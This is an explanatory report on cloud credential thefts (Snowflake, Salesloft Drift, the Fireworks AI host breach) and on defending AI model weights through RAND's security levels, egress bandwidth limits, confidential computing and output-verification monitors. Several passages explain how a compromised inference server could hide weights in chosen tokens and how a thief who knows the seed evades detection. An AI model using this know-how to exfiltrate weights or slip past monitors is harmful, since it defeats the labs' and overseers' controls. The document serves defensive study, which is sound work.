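Most of the passwords came from infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords, browser cookies and other data from the computers it infects. Criminals sell or share the stolen data in large bundles, which buyers can search for logins to a particular service. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), the oldest infection behind a password in this campaign dated from November 2020. In several cases the infected computer belonged to a contractor who also used it for games and pirated software. Contractors often work for several companies, so one infection can expose logins to all of them.

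TechTarget quotes Mandiant's finding that at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had "prior credential exposure", meaning their login details had already leaked.

An old stolen password was often enough to log in to the affected accounts, according to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*. The accounts did not require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, and in many cases nobody had changed the password for as long as four years. The customers had also not set up network allow lists, which restrict logins to known addresses.

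The leaked passwords were the earliest available warning. The Stack reported that Mandiant found hundreds of Snowflake customers' logins among the stolen data. A company that searched such data for its own logins could have changed its passwords months or years before the thefts. Krebs on Security wrote that hackers learned at the end of 2023 how much sensitive data large companies kept in poorly protected Snowflake accounts. The first known break-in came on 14 April 2024.

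### AT&T and Ticketmaster

AT&T disclosed the theft to investors on 12 July 2024. In the filing, which Board Cybersecurity (2024) reproduces, AT&T said that thieves had copied files from its workspace on a third-party cloud platform between 14 and 25 April. JD Supra identifies the platform as Snowflake. The files contained records of calls and texts, but not their content, from May to October 2022 and from one day in January 2023. They covered nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers. In a letter to the company, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) said that over 90 million people were at risk.

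On 31 May, Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, reported unauthorised activity in a third-party cloud database that held mainly Ticketmaster data (Board Cybersecurity, *2024-05-31 Live Nation Entertainment, Inc. Cybersecurity Incident*, 2024). The Record's *Live Nation confirms Ticketmaster breach after hackers hawk stolen info* reported that a criminal group called ShinyHunters advertised 1.3 TB of data on 560 million people. Both numbers come from the sellers, who had a reason to exaggerate. If the size is right, the stolen data was as large as the weights of a model with 650 billion parameters at two bytes each.

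Canadian police arrested a suspect, Alexander Moucka, on 30 October 2024 at the request of the United States. A US indictment accused the hackers of extorting $2.5 million from three victims, according to news linked by ETDA, a Thai government agency that keeps a public list of hacking groups.

### How the data left

Mandiant (2024) published a guide on 17 June to help Snowflake customers search their own records for signs of theft. A typical theft, as far as the guide allows one to reconstruct it, went like this:

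1. The thief logged in with a customer's password and used a common database program to list what the account contained.
2. The thief ran more precise queries with a second program, and checked which tables the stolen login could read.
3. The thief had Snowflake copy the chosen tables into compressed files in a stage, a holding area for files on their way in or out.
4. The thief downloaded the files with Snowflake's own command-line program.

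The thieves sent the data to servers they had rented and to the file-storage service Mega, according to Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*. The data went straight from Snowflake's environment, without crossing the victims' own networks. AT&T's sensors could have recorded the call data only when the company loaded it into Snowflake, which was a legitimate transfer.

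The password theft was just as hard for the customers to see. Some of the infected computers were personal or belonged to contractors, so they may not have been running the customers' security software.

### What Snowflake's records contained

Snowflake keeps a login history and a query history for each customer. The customer's administrators can search both, and by default they go back 365 days. A login entry includes the user name, the IP address and whether the login succeeded. The query history serves the same purpose as a storage bucket's data-event log. Each entry includes the query's text and time and can be traced to the login behind it, so an investigator with one suspicious IP address can list every query made through logins from that address.

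Mandiant found several traces of the group in these records:

- The stolen logins suddenly read many more tables than usual. Most employees and programs use the same few tables, but a thief has to look around to find out what is there.
- In several cases, the thief made a large number of permission checks on named users shortly before taking data.
- In one set of records, the thief repeated several thousand identical queries on three separate days.
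- The thief used different programs for exploring the account and for downloading the data. Snowflake records the name of each program, so one that the company doesn't normally use may stand out.

A defender can look for all of these without knowing how much data left. The first resembles the bucket listing in Capital One's logs, because in both cases the thief had valid credentials but didn't know where the valuable data was. This sign may be weaker at an AI lab, because somebody who already knows the name of the weights file can go straight to it.

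Companies' backup programs also copy tables into stages, and Mandiant had to filter out several kinds of routine job when searching for these traces. A busy program can run so many queries that a thief's exploration doesn't stand out in the total. Mandiant therefore suggests comparing each day's activity with the average for the same user or program, which makes a sudden burst from a quiet account easier to see.

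The platform's byte counts are a poor substitute for egress monitoring. Snowflake's query records include the amount of data sent over the network, but Mandiant learned from Snowflake that this figure was not entirely accurate, and warned investigators not to use it to estimate the size of a theft. Mandiant had planned a range of searches based on network activity, but found only two reliable enough to keep, one for password guessing and one for high rates of failed logins. Neither would help much here, since a thief with the right password can log in on the first attempt.

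A thief can also have Snowflake write files to outside cloud storage by creating a stage that points there. Snowflake keeps the storage address on record even if the thief deletes the stage, so a customer can check these records for buckets it doesn't recognise. Thieves use the same approach on ordinary cloud storage. In a case from Mandiant's 2025 report, an intruder found cloud keys in plain text on a company's office network, then used them to copy data from the company's buckets to the intruder's own bucket on the same cloud. Using a bucket on the same cloud helped the copying blend in with legitimate activity in the logs.

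The 365-day limit matters when passwords stay valid for years. A customer who searched in June 2024 could see back only to June 2023. If someone had stolen a password in November 2020 and used it before June 2023, the entries would have expired, and the customer could not rule out an earlier data theft. A lab that keeps weights or training data on such a platform can avoid this problem by regularly copying the records to its own storage.

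Other platforms may offer less logging. Mandiant reports that even essential audit logs can depend on a customer's subscription level. It says this slowed or harmed many cloud investigations because customers had wrongly assumed their subscriptions included more detailed logs.

### Who noticed first

AT&T learned of its loss on 19 April, when a criminal claimed to have its call records. It started investigating immediately, but the thieves kept copying files until 25 April.

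Mandiant's investigation also began with stolen data. In April it received intelligence about stolen database records, which it later traced to one organisation's Snowflake account, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Mandiant told the organisation, which then hired it to investigate. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Mandiant started work on the stolen records on 19 April and first confirmed a connection to Snowflake on 14 May, 25 days later. Stolen records don't necessarily show which system they came from, and the thief may still have access until someone works that out.

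Live Nation did somewhat better, identifying the unauthorised activity on 20 May, a week before someone offered the data for sale. But it did not say what it had noticed, or whether it had found the activity itself or acted on a tip.

Snowflake became aware of the attacks on 23 May, 39 days after the first known break-in, and disclosed them on 30 May. It was probably in the best position to detect them, because it could check whether the same IP address was logging in to the accounts of many unrelated companies. Each customer could see only that someone had logged in from an unfamiliar address, which may happen when an employee travels. By 5 June, Snowflake was blocking addresses it linked to the thefts and suspending user accounts that showed strong signs of malicious activity.

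The people in AT&T's records waited longest to learn of the theft, which the company announced 84 days after first hearing of it. The Justice Department had decided in May and again in June that a delay in telling the public was justified, according to Michigan Public's *AT&T says hackers stole 2022 call and text data from 'nearly all'* (2024).

In Mandiant's 2024 investigations, which covered intrusions of every kind, 57% of organisations first learned of the break-in from an outsider, and in 14% of cases that outsider was the attacker. Attackers who announced themselves had typically been inside for five days, because extortionists want to be paid quickly. When police, security companies or other outsiders gave the warning, the intruder had been inside for a median of 26 days, compared with 10 when organisations found the intruder themselves. The 26-day and 10-day medians are more relevant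 to a lab whose weights are stolen, because the thief would have no reason to announce the theft.

### Who was responsible

Snowflake attributed the thefts to its customers' logins, which it said "were exposed through unrelated cyber threat activity" (quoted by Chris Hines in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group). Mandiant found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems and traced every case it handled to a customer's stolen login. Mandiant was not neutral, because Snowflake had brought it in to help with the investigation. But it was also working for some of the affected customers, who would have had an interest in a different finding.

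Reports from two companies that track stolen data raised some doubts about Snowflake's own security. Hudson Rock and SOS Intelligence each reported finding a different Snowflake employee's login in criminal data dumps. The Stack covered both findings and wrote that nobody alleged these logins had exposed customers' data. It also mentioned a later post in which Hudson Rock suggested that Snowflake had threatened it with legal action.

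Cloud providers are usually responsible for protecting the underlying machines and software, while customers are responsible for protecting their data and deciding who can reach it. On this view, the passwords were the customers' responsibility, and Snowflake had given them the tools they needed, including second factors and allow lists. Critics replied that Snowflake had let customers keep highly sensitive data in accounts that a password alone could open.

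The facts support Snowflake's account of how the thieves got in and its critics' account of why there were so many victims. When more than a hundred customers leave the same protection off, the cause is partly the provider's default settings and not only the carelessness of individual companies. Snowflake could also see which accounts lacked a second factor and could change the default for everyone.

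In June 2024, Snowflake was planning to require customers to adopt stronger controls, such as a second factor or network restrictions, according to an article that Vulners republished. From October 2024, it required a second factor by default for people logging in to new accounts, and it later announced that it would gradually end password-only logins in existing ones.

A lab that places its weights with an AI hosting firm has to settle the same division of work. The contract should state which login and read records the lab can see, how long the host keeps them, and which company monitors them. Otherwise each may assume the other is doing so.

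### Salesloft Drift and stolen tokens

A second factor protects logins by people, but programs often connect to a service with an access token. The service issues this string of characters after the account's owner approves the connection, and from then on the program presents it instead of a password.

In August 2025 thieves stole a large number of these tokens from Salesloft, an American software company. Salesloft's chatbot, Drift, talks to visitors on companies' websites and passes on promising sales leads. To do this it needed access to customers' accounts at Salesforce, a platform that stores sales records, and Salesloft held the tokens for that access. The thieves used them to take data from those accounts. Krebs on Security reported that Google then warned the problem was much wider. The thieves also had valid tokens for hundreds of other services that customers could connect to Salesloft,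 including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI and Amazon S3.

On 20 August, Salesloft told customers about a security problem with Drift, and Google issued a wider warning the following week. Many of the affected companies therefore heard from a supplier or from Google that somebody might be reading data in their accounts.

This case is harder to defend against than Snowflake's because the tokens would have worked even if the customers had used long, recently changed passwords and a second factor on every account. The customers also had to consider a company that didn't store their data and only had permission to access it. A firm that lists the suppliers holding its sensitive files might well leave out the maker of its website chatbot.

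For AI labs, the tokens for cloud storage are the most worrying. If a lab lets a supplier's program read a bucket that contains weights, a thief with the supplier's token can read them too, and the lab's data-event log will show requests from an approved program. The IP address may reveal the theft if the lab knows which addresses the supplier normally uses. The files requested are another clue, since a sales tool has no reason to open a checkpoint. The lab can prevent the theft by limiting each token to the files the program needs, and reduce the risk further by cancelling tokens that are no longer in use.

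Thieves still look for ways around the second factor. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders collect long-lived tokens to get past standard defences, and that they increasingly trick people by phone. Email phishing accounted for only 6% of intrusions in 2025. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) describes thieves who use the name ShinyHunters, under which the Ticketmaster data also went on sale. They phone employees and direct them to fake login pages with the company's branding. There they collect the employee's single sign-on login, which opens many of the company's services, and then register their own device as the second factor.

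The company's login system records that registration. Employees rarely add a new device, and the thief has to add one before taking any data, so an alert on new registrations could give a lab time to block the account.

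## 2024 to 2026: plans to protect model weights by watching the network

The thieves in the earlier cases took voter analytics, credit card applications and call records. By 2024 security researchers were also treating model weights as a target, and much of their advice relied on the size of the files. The weights of a large model take up terabytes. If a thief can copy them out only through a network connection that the lab monitors and keeps at limited bandwidth, the theft is slow and easy to notice.

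### RAND's list of threats

In May 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a report on protecting the weights of the most advanced models, based partly on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government (RAND 2024). It concentrated on weights because they combine the results of all the expensive work of making a model, and a thief who has them needs little else to use it. The report cited estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million and that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to work that out from the weights.

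The report lists 38 attack vectors, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and defines five security levels. A lab at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND wrote that no lab could reach it yet.

Several of RAND's attack vectors match the cloud thefts described so far. RAND lists Capital One's firewall under incorrect configuration, along with a 2023 incident in which Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of internal data because an Azure access token gave access to more than its creator intended. Other vectors cover exposed credentials and vendors that hold a lab's information.

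An extra, less secure copy of the weights is the attack vector that matters most here. It might be a backup, a checkpoint left over from training, or a temporary copy that a researcher made and everyone forgot. RAND warns that a thief can steal such a copy even if the lab's security is otherwise comprehensive.

RAND's experts mostly agreed on how feasible it is to exploit stolen credentials, wrong settings and stray copies. They disagreed much more about spies, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers.

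### Fewer copies and narrower access

RAND's rules on copies become stricter with each level. At level 2, a lab keeps weights only on servers, and either blocks unapproved copies or regularly searches its network for them. At level 3, it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, possibly with separate copies for training, research and serving customers. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and at most 20 people can make one.

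Level 3 also rules out reading the weights directly. Even authorised staff work through a narrow interface that makes copying difficult. The simplest interface takes in text and returns the model's answer. Researchers who need more freedom can run their own code on a server that limits how much data it returns, or work in a guarded room on a computer with no outside connections.

For the restricted server, RAND suggests capping total output at 1% of the weights' size per year. It also suggests allowing each researcher 1 GB a month, with a maximum of 50 accounts. For the two-terabyte model, the first limit allows 20 GB a year, while the second allows up to 600 GB, almost a third of the model. A lab would do better to set the yearly total first and divide it among its researchers. Because compression shortens the transfer, RAND advises setting limits as if the model were at least ten times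 smaller than it is.

Level 4 moves the limit into hardware, for example with low-capacity cables, and applies it to every connection out of the protected machines. RAND's example is a limit of 5% of the weights' size per year. For the two-terabyte model, that is about 25 kilobits per second, and copying all the weights would take 20 years.

The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and easy to fit with normal work, while others thought they would do little to stop thieves and would severely harm legitimate users.

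RAND also recommends that labs monitor use of the weights. At level 2, labs would log every sensitive interaction in a record nobody can edit. At level 3, they would add automatic alerts for signs such as a jump in traffic, unusually long connections or model output that isn't readable text. RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, with an alarm that goes off when anyone opens it. Many of its experts doubted that such traps work.

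At level 4, the lab tests its network exits with software that tries to send itself out. Some classified government networks are already tested this way, and one expert told RAND that those supposedly isolated networks had about 300 unintended communications a year.

### Anthropic's limits on outgoing traffic

A year later, the AI developer Anthropic said it had begun to use limits of this kind. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures that accompanied the release of the company's model Claude Opus 4. The more than 100 new controls include "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic considers this measure more experimental than the others it highlights, many of which follow established practice.

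Anthropic says that to set the limits, it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and how, and that this already helps it detect intrusions. It expects to lower the limits over time, until even an intruder who controls much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed. In its announcement, Anthropic also said that its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

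Anthropic also requires employees who want access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. This control could stop some thefts that a bandwidth limit would miss, because it restricts who may read the weights, whatever route the data takes. It helps protect weights in a storage bucket only if the bucket's own permissions enforce it.

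The whole programme is meant to defend against criminals, corporate spies and employees who have no access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic excluded state programmes that target it specifically, and employees who do have such access. Anthropic requires outside partners that run its models to have equivalent security. The controls it names for them include audit logs and access approval, but not bandwidth limits.

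### Weights hidden in a model's answers

A company with many customers can't set a very low limit on the data leaving its inference servers, the machines that run the model for those customers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that such companies often move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres each day. If 500 GB of that is outgoing text, the company sends out as much data as the two-terabyte model contains every four days. A thief who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in that text. The server might choose between two equally natural words to signal a 0 or a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer would decode the answers.

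Rinberg and colleagues' defence relies on the way models choose words. For each position in an answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the server then picks one with the help of random numbers. A starting value called a seed determines those numbers. Anyone who runs the same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore get nearly the same answer, which makes checking possible:

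1. A separate server, through which all answers pass, logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A trusted verification server picks logged answers at random and runs the same model on them.
3. It estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose each token with that seed, and flags unlikely choices.
4. The security team investigates large discrepancies.

The verification server can check an answer by processing the whole text in one pass, which is several times faster than generating it again. The choice of answers to check must be secret, because a thief who could predict it would hide data only in the unchecked answers.

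Even honest servers don't reproduce an answer perfectly. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order they add them in, and when two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model outputs. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of the tokens in their experiments could change in this way.

The thief has to hide data within that honest variation. If the verifier would accept any of *n* tokens at a position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *n* bits. Two acceptable tokens can therefore carry one bit, while a position with only one acceptable token can carry nothing. Adding up these limits over an answer gives a ceiling on the leak that holds for any method of hiding data.

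Rinberg and colleagues measured this ceiling on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information a thief could send to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. They calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would therefore take more than 200 days instead of one. The two-terabyte model would take over a year.

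The paper gives two different false alarm rates for this result, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. At a busy service, that hundredfold difference would determine whether staff could investigate the alerts.

### Adding up evidence across answers

Rinberg and colleagues scored individual tokens and left it to each company to decide when the scores justify an alarm. A patient thief might leave too little evidence in any single answer. In October 2026 Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, proposed a way to accumulate weak evidence over many answers. (Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.)

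Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so counting answers that contain one would not work well. The new monitor also checks whether the top two tokens were nearly tied. Honest mismatches usually occur when they are, so a mismatch is more suspicious when one token was clearly ahead.

The monitor first examines answers from a period when the lab trusts the server. From these it calculates *q*, a cautious upper estimate of how often an honest answer contains a mismatch with a gap above some threshold. It then starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each new answer, multiplies the score by

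1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts and depends only on earlier answers. If the server is honest, *A* averages no more than *q*, so the score should not grow on average. A theorem published by Jean Ville in 1939 then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching the alarm level of 200.

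The monitor averages the scores for seven thresholds. The chance of any false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitor runs, including 0.5% allowed for an unlucky estimate of *q*. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and equipment resemble those of the trusted period. It could fail if customers start asking for different things, or if a server was already compromised when the lab calibrated the monitor.

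Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 sequences of 250 answers each, which they made by resampling one set of test answers. When the thief didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every sequence, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. A thief who knows the seed can work out which token the verifier expects and change only near-ties. Against this thief, the results varied widely, even at the highest rate of leakage that the paper tested for each model:

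| Model | Hidden bits per token | Sequences caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They produced roughly three to four times as many honest mismatches per token as the others, which made it easier for the thief to hide data among them. According to the paper, four models are too few to show that this design causes the difference.

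Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried Rinberg and colleagues' token categories, raising an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. That rule flagged almost every honest sequence and missed the thief who lacked the seed. Because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose the alarm rule themselves, the comparison shows the need to combine evidence more than it shows the quality of the original scores.

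The undetected leaks are still very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the two-terabyte model would take about 530 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would need almost six years to produce them. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the average length in that test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also conclude that their method may slow the theft of weights enough to protect them, but does not protect small secrets.

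### A readable copy in ordinary storage

Both papers assume a thief who controls an inference server and has to send the weights out through the server's answers. Rinberg and colleagues assume the server has no other connection to the outside, and they say their method does not cover someone who uploads the weights from a developer's laptop. Anthropic's bandwidth limits similarly apply to an intruder who has to move the weights out of a protected environment. These are good defences against such an intruder, and the large size of the weights helps.

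These plans fail if a readable copy of the same weights is also stored in an ordinary bucket. A thief with an engineer's credentials can then bypass the inference servers and make a server-side copy. The verification server would still find nothing wrong with the inference servers' answers, and measured outgoing traffic would not rise.

Labs have practical reasons to keep copies of model weights in cloud storage buckets. Training programs regularly save checkpoints, inference servers have to load the model from somewhere, and a lab that spent millions on training will want a backup. But RAND recommends a narrow interface to the weights, and a bucket is designed to let anyone with permission retrieve whole files. The lab also can't install a slower cable between two of its provider's storage systems. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the isolation it wants at security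 level 4.

RAND's advice addresses this problem through its rules on copies and direct access, so a lab that adopted only the bandwidth limit would miss it. Anthropic lists misconfigured cloud resources among the threats it considered and restricts where it stores weights, but it doesn't explain how its bandwidth controls treat a copy that the cloud provider makes.

### Keys released only to verified hardware

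Encryption can make the assumption true again if the stored copy is useless without a key that the thief can't get. The storage service's own encryption doesn't stop a thief with valid credentials, so the lab has to encrypt the files itself and control which machines get the key.

Confidential computing is a way to do this. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's administrator can't look into. In one common design, the key is released as follows:

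1. When a server starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the program in its protected area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
2. The server sends the signed fingerprint to a key service.
3. The key service checks that the chip is genuine and that the fingerprint is on the lab's list of approved programs.
4. If so, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.
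5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and sends out only the model's answers.

A thief who has copied the bucket can't get the key with an engineer's login, because the service checks the machine and its program. RAND describes a stricter version, in which the protected area generates the key and never releases it. This version is harder to use when thousands of servers have to open the same file. RAND adds that the lab must audit the program and make sure it can't output the weights or the key.

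The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights. But in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production, and the versions for AI chips lacked protection against physical attacks.

If a lab encrypts every stored copy this way, readable weights exist only inside running servers. A thief has to break into one of those servers and get the weights out through its connections, so bandwidth limits and output checks are useful again.

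Encrypting every copy of the weights is difficult. Researchers debug models and study how they work, and RAND points out that popular software for both purposes needs full access to the weights. A thief needs only one unencrypted checkpoint, even one saved for a single experiment. Training machines also have to encrypt each checkpoint before it reaches the storage bucket.

The list of approved programs needs protection too. Someone who can edit it could add a program that writes out the weights, and the key service would then give the key to a genuine chip running that program. A lab can require two people to approve each change, and logs of key use may show that the key was released to an unfamiliar machine.

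The key is only 32 bytes long, so no practical bandwidth limit would stop a thief from sending it out. A thief could copy the encrypted weights now and wait for a flaw in an approved program that exposes the key. Changing the key would then protect the lab's own copies but not the stolen one. A lab therefore has reason to watch for copying even when the files are encrypted, because learning of a theft early lets it look for such flaws before the thief finds one.

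## 2026: attacks on companies that host other firms' AI models

Many companies pay a hosting firm to run AI models for them. The host receives their prompts and, for customised models, their training data. It also stores the finished weights and needs a readable copy whenever a server loads the model. In October 2026, thieves broke into one such host, Fireworks AI, and accessed keys, datasets and incomplete model weights. As in the Snowflake thefts, customers lost data they had entrusted to another company.

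Fireworks is a Californian firm founded in 2022, with more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, and lets customers train their own versions, whose weights may be secret.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks

On 6 October, Fireworks found that an outsider was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's first bulletin, which said the outsider had reached environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts) in a limited number of customer accounts. The variables belonged to evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Customers had stored access tokens and API keys in them. Programs present these credentials to use a service, so the outsider had credentials for systems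 outside Fireworks. At that stage, Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (prompts and answers).

The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and ran what Fireworks called "an unauthorized workload", which led to further losses of customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

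*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Fireworks AI's bulletins, dates the first one to 9 October. It reports that the company detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

On 9 November, Fireworks published a longer list of what the thieves had reached, which included account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Claims Journal ties this list to the first intrusion, but Greig mentions datasets and other AI-related data when describing the second, so it is unclear which intrusion exposed the weights.

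If it was the first, the October bulletin did not report the most serious loss. A customer that relied on it could have believed for 31 days that its models were safe. Investigators often need weeks to determine what a thief read, so an early statement that there is no evidence of access is weak evidence that none took place. A lab in this position would do better to assume that its weights are exposed until the host can produce records of who read them.

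Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that Fireworks found no impact on three of its products, including the one that answers customers' prompts. 杨 reports that by default these products keep no customer data after use, which leaves less for a thief to find. But a host has to store a model's weights for as long as it runs the model.

Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and reported the attack to the police. It replaced credentials, removed excess permissions, isolated affected systems and strengthened its logging. Fireworks also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for some types of jobs.

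### What incomplete weights are worth

Fireworks has not said how the thieves first got its internal credentials. It is also not publicly known whether anyone could run the models they reached. Nor is it known how the data left, so an outsider can't tell whether egress monitoring at Fireworks would have caught the theft. The company wrote that the breach "impacted" the models, which could mean that the thieves copied the weights or only that they could have copied them.

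The word "incomplete" has at least two possible meanings. It may mean that the model's training had not finished, which is how 杨 reads it, translating the phrase as "unfinished model weights". A checkpoint saved during training normally contains every number the model needs, so a thief can run it, although it may perform worse than the final version. Or the thieves may have reached only part of a model. Developers usually split a large model's weights across many files, and the model won't run properly if some are missing.

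Missing files matter less if the customer started from an open-weight model. Customising a model can leave many of its weights unchanged, so the thief may be able to fill the gaps by downloading the original. Some customisation methods store only the changes, in a small separate file. If the changes to the two-terabyte model from the earlier examples take up 1% of its size, the file is 20 GB and takes less than three minutes to send at 1 Gbit/s. A bandwidth limit designed around terabytes of weights would give this customer little protection, even if the thief sent the file through a network the host was watching.

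### Uber

On 7 October, someone used a service provider's stolen credentials to access Uber data in the cloud, according to a notice to Iowa's attorney general described in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026). The data included images of driver's licences and the text extracted from them: names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, reports that Uber's notice in Oregon put the number of people affected at 149,346. Of these, 2,999 lived in Iowa.

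Uber did not name the provider in its California notice. TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks, and the dates are consistent with that, but Uber had not confirmed it by mid-November. According to the notice, as reported in Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), the provider warned Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut its data connections to the provider. On 13 October, Uber's investigation established that the intruder had accessed personal information. Uber said it had found no misuse of the data.

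If the provider was Fireworks, the thief opened Uber's data the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials, and Uber heard about it two days later. A host needs time to find out which customers a thief has reached, but a general warning on 6 October to every customer whose storage Fireworks could open might have let Uber disable the credentials before the thief used them.

The data was in a cloud storage environment that Uber had built specifically for the provider's work. Delgado (2026) writes in *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor* that Uber's Cloud Security team oversaw this environment. The team had alerts for unauthorised access, but none fired because, according to Uber, the intruder "used valid credentials".

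This is only a partial explanation, because a thief with valid credentials can still trigger an alert by connecting from an unfamiliar address or reading an unusually large amount of data. The Capital One thief's requests, for example, stood out in the bank's logs. Uber's statement suggests that its alerts depended on whether the provider's credentials were genuine, not on how they were being used.

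Uber limited the damage in one respect, because the stolen credentials did not give access to any other Uber systems. Delgado also recommends deleting files from a supplier's storage once the supplier has finished with them. An AI lab that sends a model to a host for a two-week test would therefore remove the weights when the test ends, so that a later intruder could not steal them from the host.

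### Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, published its own account, *An update on our recent security incident*, on 13 November. The company says it had issued Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket that it used to share data with Fireworks. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy data from the bucket.

The key gave read-only access, so a thief could copy files but not alter or delete them. Any model weights in the same bucket would have been just as exposed.

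The bucket contained traces, which are records of what Cursor's coding agent did for its users. Most dated from 2025, and they came from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not switched on the product's privacy setting. A small number of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. From there, the theft spread:

1. The attacker used credentials from the traces to enter some of the online tools that Cursor's staff work with.
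2. In those tools the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails, and more credentials, which users had sent to the support team.
3. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to place a malicious copy of a popular programming extension in Cursor's extension marketplace.

The malicious copy was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked it.

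Cursor did better than Uber in one way, because its own monitoring detected unauthorised activity. Cursor then disabled the key and began cancelling other credentials. But it doesn't say whether the monitoring detected the copying from the bucket or only the later activity in its tools. This matters a lot to an AI lab, because an alert at the later stage would come after the weights had been stolen, and a thief who wanted only the weights would have no reason to go on to that stage.

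Since the attack, Cursor has restricted its service providers' credentials to certain networks "where possible". The restriction is part of an access boundary, but it would not stop a thief who works from the provider's machines, as the second intruder at Fireworks did. To set it up, a customer also has to know which addresses the provider normally uses, which may be difficult if the provider rents machines from several clouds.

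### Notion

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify conversations between its customers and its AI assistant. It learned of its loss in stages, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026):

- On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that thieves had accessed a small set of data. Notion found that it contained only artificial test data.
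- On 3 and 4 November, Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted everything it had stored there.
- On 6 November, Fireworks told Notion that the thieves might also have accessed customer data.
- On 8 November, Fireworks confirmed which data the thieves had reached. Notion examined it, found chat transcripts, and contacted the affected customers the next day.

The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. Notion pointed out that nobody had breached its own systems, which also meant it had to wait for Fireworks to identify the stolen data. Uber and Cursor had given the host access to their own storage, where they could in principle record every read. Notion had instead sent its data to the host, so the useful records were at Fireworks.

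A lab that works with a host can choose between these arrangements, at least in part. If the weights stay in the lab's own bucket and the host's servers fetch them at startup, the lab can log each fetch. But the servers then hold a copy too, and the lab's log does not show a theft from a server.

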